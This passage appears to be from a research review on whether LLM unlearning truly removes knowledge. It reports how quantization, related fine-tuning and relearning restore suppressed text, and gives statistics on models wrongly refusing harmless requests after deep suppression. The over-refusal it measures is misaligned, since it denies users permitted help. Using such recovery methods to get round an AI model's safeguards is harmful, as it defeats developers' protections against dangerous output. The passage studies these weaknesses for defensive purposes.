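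Some harmless data revives forgotten text more than other harmless data does. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that training on general information about the Harry Potter series could make an unlearned model recite memorised passages again. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. In the unlearned model, texts with a similar structure to the forgotten ones produce gradients in nearly the same direction as the forgotten texts do. This gradient similarity is the factor $K$ in the formula for a small unlearning step, so relearning spreads between similar texts for the same reason that unlearning spreads to new prompts.

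### Rounding the parameters

Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, so that a model fits on a smaller machine. It involves no training at all, yet it can undo unlearning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, took models from the MUSE benchmark and rounded their parameters to 4 bits. These are the results for the Harry Potter books, on a scale from 0 to 100:

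| Method | Verbatim text, full precision | Verbatim text, 4 bits | Utility, full precision | Utility, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Never trained on the books | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO with KL term | 12.4 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |
| NPO with normal data | 0.4 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |

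After rounding to 4 bits, the models with a KL term recited the books and performed other tasks about as well as the rounded original, regaining the utility they had lost in unlearning. Across all the methods that protect utility, the average share of the targeted knowledge that models retained rose from 21% at full precision to 83% at 4 bits. The knowledge did not return after plain gradient ascent, but only because that method had destroyed the model. Rounding to 8 bits changed little.

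The explanation lies in how small the changes from unlearning are. Rounding to $N$ bits replaces a parameter $w$ with

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

If the largest parameter in a group is 200, the step $\Delta$ is 25 at 4 bits, and every parameter between -12.5 and 12.5 rounds to zero. At 8 bits the step is about 1.6. Suppose unlearning has moved a parameter by 0.5. If parameters are spread evenly between the steps, the move has a 32% chance of changing the 8-bit value but only a 2% chance of changing the 4-bit value. At 4 bits, most parameters therefore round to the same values in the unlearned model as in the original.

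The 2% that do change jump by a whole step of 25, so the average change is still 0.5. The argument therefore needs another assumption, presumably that unlearning depends on many small changes acting together and that a few large, scattered jumps don't have the same effect.

Unlearning changes parameters only slightly, partly because developers use low learning rates to protect utility. MUSE uses a rate of 0.00001, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained at rates up to 0.0003. Yao and colleagues used 0.00002 or less for the OPT models, so those models may be vulnerable too.

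Zhang and colleagues tried higher learning rates, updating only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. For gradient ascent with a KL term, this lowered the 4-bit model's score for verbatim text from 75.6 to 16.4, but its utility fell from 51.3 to 35.5. Results also depended heavily on the settings. *QUAIL* (2026) explains the failure in much the same way and proposes an unlearning method that allows for rounding.

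### Information left in the weights

Recovered answers show that information was still there, but a developer would like to know how much is left before anything brings it back. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $\theta$ be the trained parameters and $U(\theta)$ the parameters after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact if and only if

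$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information. If history had gone differently and the answer were 1949, the unlearned parameters would then look no different, apart from the randomness of training.

One study tested indirectly whether unlearning had removed facts from Llama 3 or only suppressed them. The researchers made the model unlearn a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then retrained it on four-fifths of those facts and tested it on the other 157. Since the retraining facts gave no clues to the rest, any improvement on the 157 had to come from information that unlearning had left in the model.

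After unlearning and retraining, accuracy on facts the model had learned in pretraining returned to at least 88% of the level the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for gradient ascent combined with training on normal data, for RMU, and for training on wrong answers. With RMU, the dates remained recoverable even when the unlearning was strong enough to ruin the model's other knowledge.

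The result differed for invented birthdays that the model had learned by fine-tuning just before unlearning. Recovery stayed high after RMU but was below 35% after the other two methods. Guessing gives about 25% on such questions, so if the original model scored close to 100%, little was left to recover.

The copyright result of Yao and colleagues may not fully carry over to books learned in pretraining. They fine-tuned their models on the Harry Potter novel immediately before unlearning it, which may have made it easier to remove. Even recently learned text can survive unlearning, however, since the MUSE models had also learned the books by fine-tuning and rounding their weights brought the text back. Deeb and Roger's test can prove that information remains but not that it is gone, because another method might recover more.

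Training a model to give the right outputs can suppress a capability without removing it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean, and an ideal comparison model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the ideal model's next-token probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost identical. By the usual standard, this was perfect unlearning. Yet when they trained both models on Korean, the originally bilingual one learned it much faster. A model with random initial parameters, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the ideal model.

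### Preference training leaves the ability in place too

RLHF rewards a model for better answers and does not aim to remove abilities. A model can earn the reward by declining requests it could fulfil, and Lee and colleagues say that such training leaves the underlying capabilities intact. Attacks have extracted much of what models were supposed to withhold, both after safety training and after unlearning.

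*From Theft to Bomb-Making* comes closest to comparing DPO and unlearning on equal terms. Zhang and colleagues found that DPO made harmful answers about as unlikely as unlearning did, but only with a small $\beta$. How strongly a method suppresses an answer therefore depends on its settings as well as on whether it is preference training or unlearning.

Deep suppression of harmful answers also made Llama refuse more harmless requests. Of 250 harmless requests that merely sound harmful, it refused 4% without safety training, 9% after DPO with a large $\beta$, 36% after DPO with a small $\beta$, and 30% after Safe Unlearning. Circuit Breaker suppressed harmful answers about as strongly with only 5% refusals, so deep suppression doesn't always cause a large rise in refusals.

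These are still measurements of output, taken before any further training. None of the durability experiments above puts an RLHF model and an unlearned one through the same later fine-tuning, so they don't show which method's effects last longer. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a reason to expect similar weaknesses in both. According to its theory, fine-tuning makes unwanted answers rarer but may leave their content unchanged, and later training can make them common again. The theory covers only knowledge acquired through fine-tuning, so it doesn't directly explain why facts learned in pretraining return.

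### Distilling the unlearned model

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to reproduce the next-token probabilities of another (the teacher). Lee and colleagues based a remedy on the result with the random initial parameters. They first applied unlearning to a model, then distilled it into a fresh student. The teacher no longer displays the unwanted ability, so the student cannot copy it. Students learned Korean in one experiment, and multiplication and division in another, much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

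Starting from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged parameters are

$$\theta_{\mathrm{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{unlearned}} + \alpha \beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ determines how much of the unlearned model to discard. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the student starts from random parameters. More damage made forgetting last better but lengthened the repair. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the data.

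Distillation at 60% of the computation for pretraining takes considerably less than retraining but far more than ordinary unlearning. For GPT-3, that 60% would be more than 30 times the computation that supervised fine-tuning and PPO took for the largest InstructGPT model. A developer who needed distillation to make unlearning last would therefore lose all the savings over RLHF, unless they already planned to distil the model to make it cheaper to run. In that case, they would only have to add an unlearning step beforehand.

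The evidence from realistic models is also weaker. On Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, a lightly damaged and repaired model relearned dual-use knowledge more slowly, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause was too little repair, since they used only 0.015% as much data as in pretraining. Distillation also passes on the teacher's faults, so if the teacher answers with whitespace, the student presumably would too.

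### Filtering the data before pretraining

A model can't reveal what it never learned, so one approach is to filter the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on dual-use biology. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of keywords, about 8% of the main pretraining data. A gentler version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep harmless documents that the keyword filter would have dropped. The classifier used less than 1% of the training computation, and all the filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors.

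The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and their general ability did not measurably suffer. When the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology didn't change, but Circuit Breaking, a baseline activation method applied after training, quickly lost its effect.

Filtering is cheap only if it is done before pretraining. A finished model would have to be pretrained again, and each newly discovered danger would require another run. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, where a web search might put it. Circuit Breaking impaired that use, so the two methods complement each other.

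The more serious limitation is that filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which developers removed toxic and other harmful text before pretraining, and the models were sometimes easier to provoke after safety training than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a scientific fact is precise and comes from few documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. It may even need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise it. A memorised passage is also precise and comes from few sources, so filtering should suit copyrighted text. It is much less suited to the harmful replies in Yao and colleagues' main experiment, many of which are insults or bad advice.

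### When suppression is enough

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require removing information, since making it hard enough to reach could be enough. Whether that is enough depends largely on who can change the model.

If users reach a model only through its developer's servers, they can't round its parameters, and they can't fine-tune it unless the developer sells that service. The developer can also check prompts and replies with a separate filter. Suppression may then be adequate if the developer tests the version it serves, after the last round of fine-tuning and quantization. Unlearning takes little enough compute to repeat after every change. Keeping the knowledge can be useful if some customers, such as medical researchers, have a good reason to ask for it.

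In some cases, suppressing the behaviour is not enough. A person who asks for the erasure of personal data, or a publisher relying on the Munich ruling on song lyrics, objects to what the parameters contain as well as what the model writes. A developer may also want strong evidence that a model *cannot* help with a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues point out that resistance to tampering provides such evidence even if the model's parameters stay private.

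Once a model's weights are released, anyone can modify them, and many people will do so for ordinary reasons, such as compressing the model to fit on a laptop or training it on their company's documents. Either change could unintentionally restore suppressed behaviour. This might not matter much if the behaviour is a rude tone. But if the suppressed knowledge is dangerous, the developer has to filter the training data or distil the model before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.
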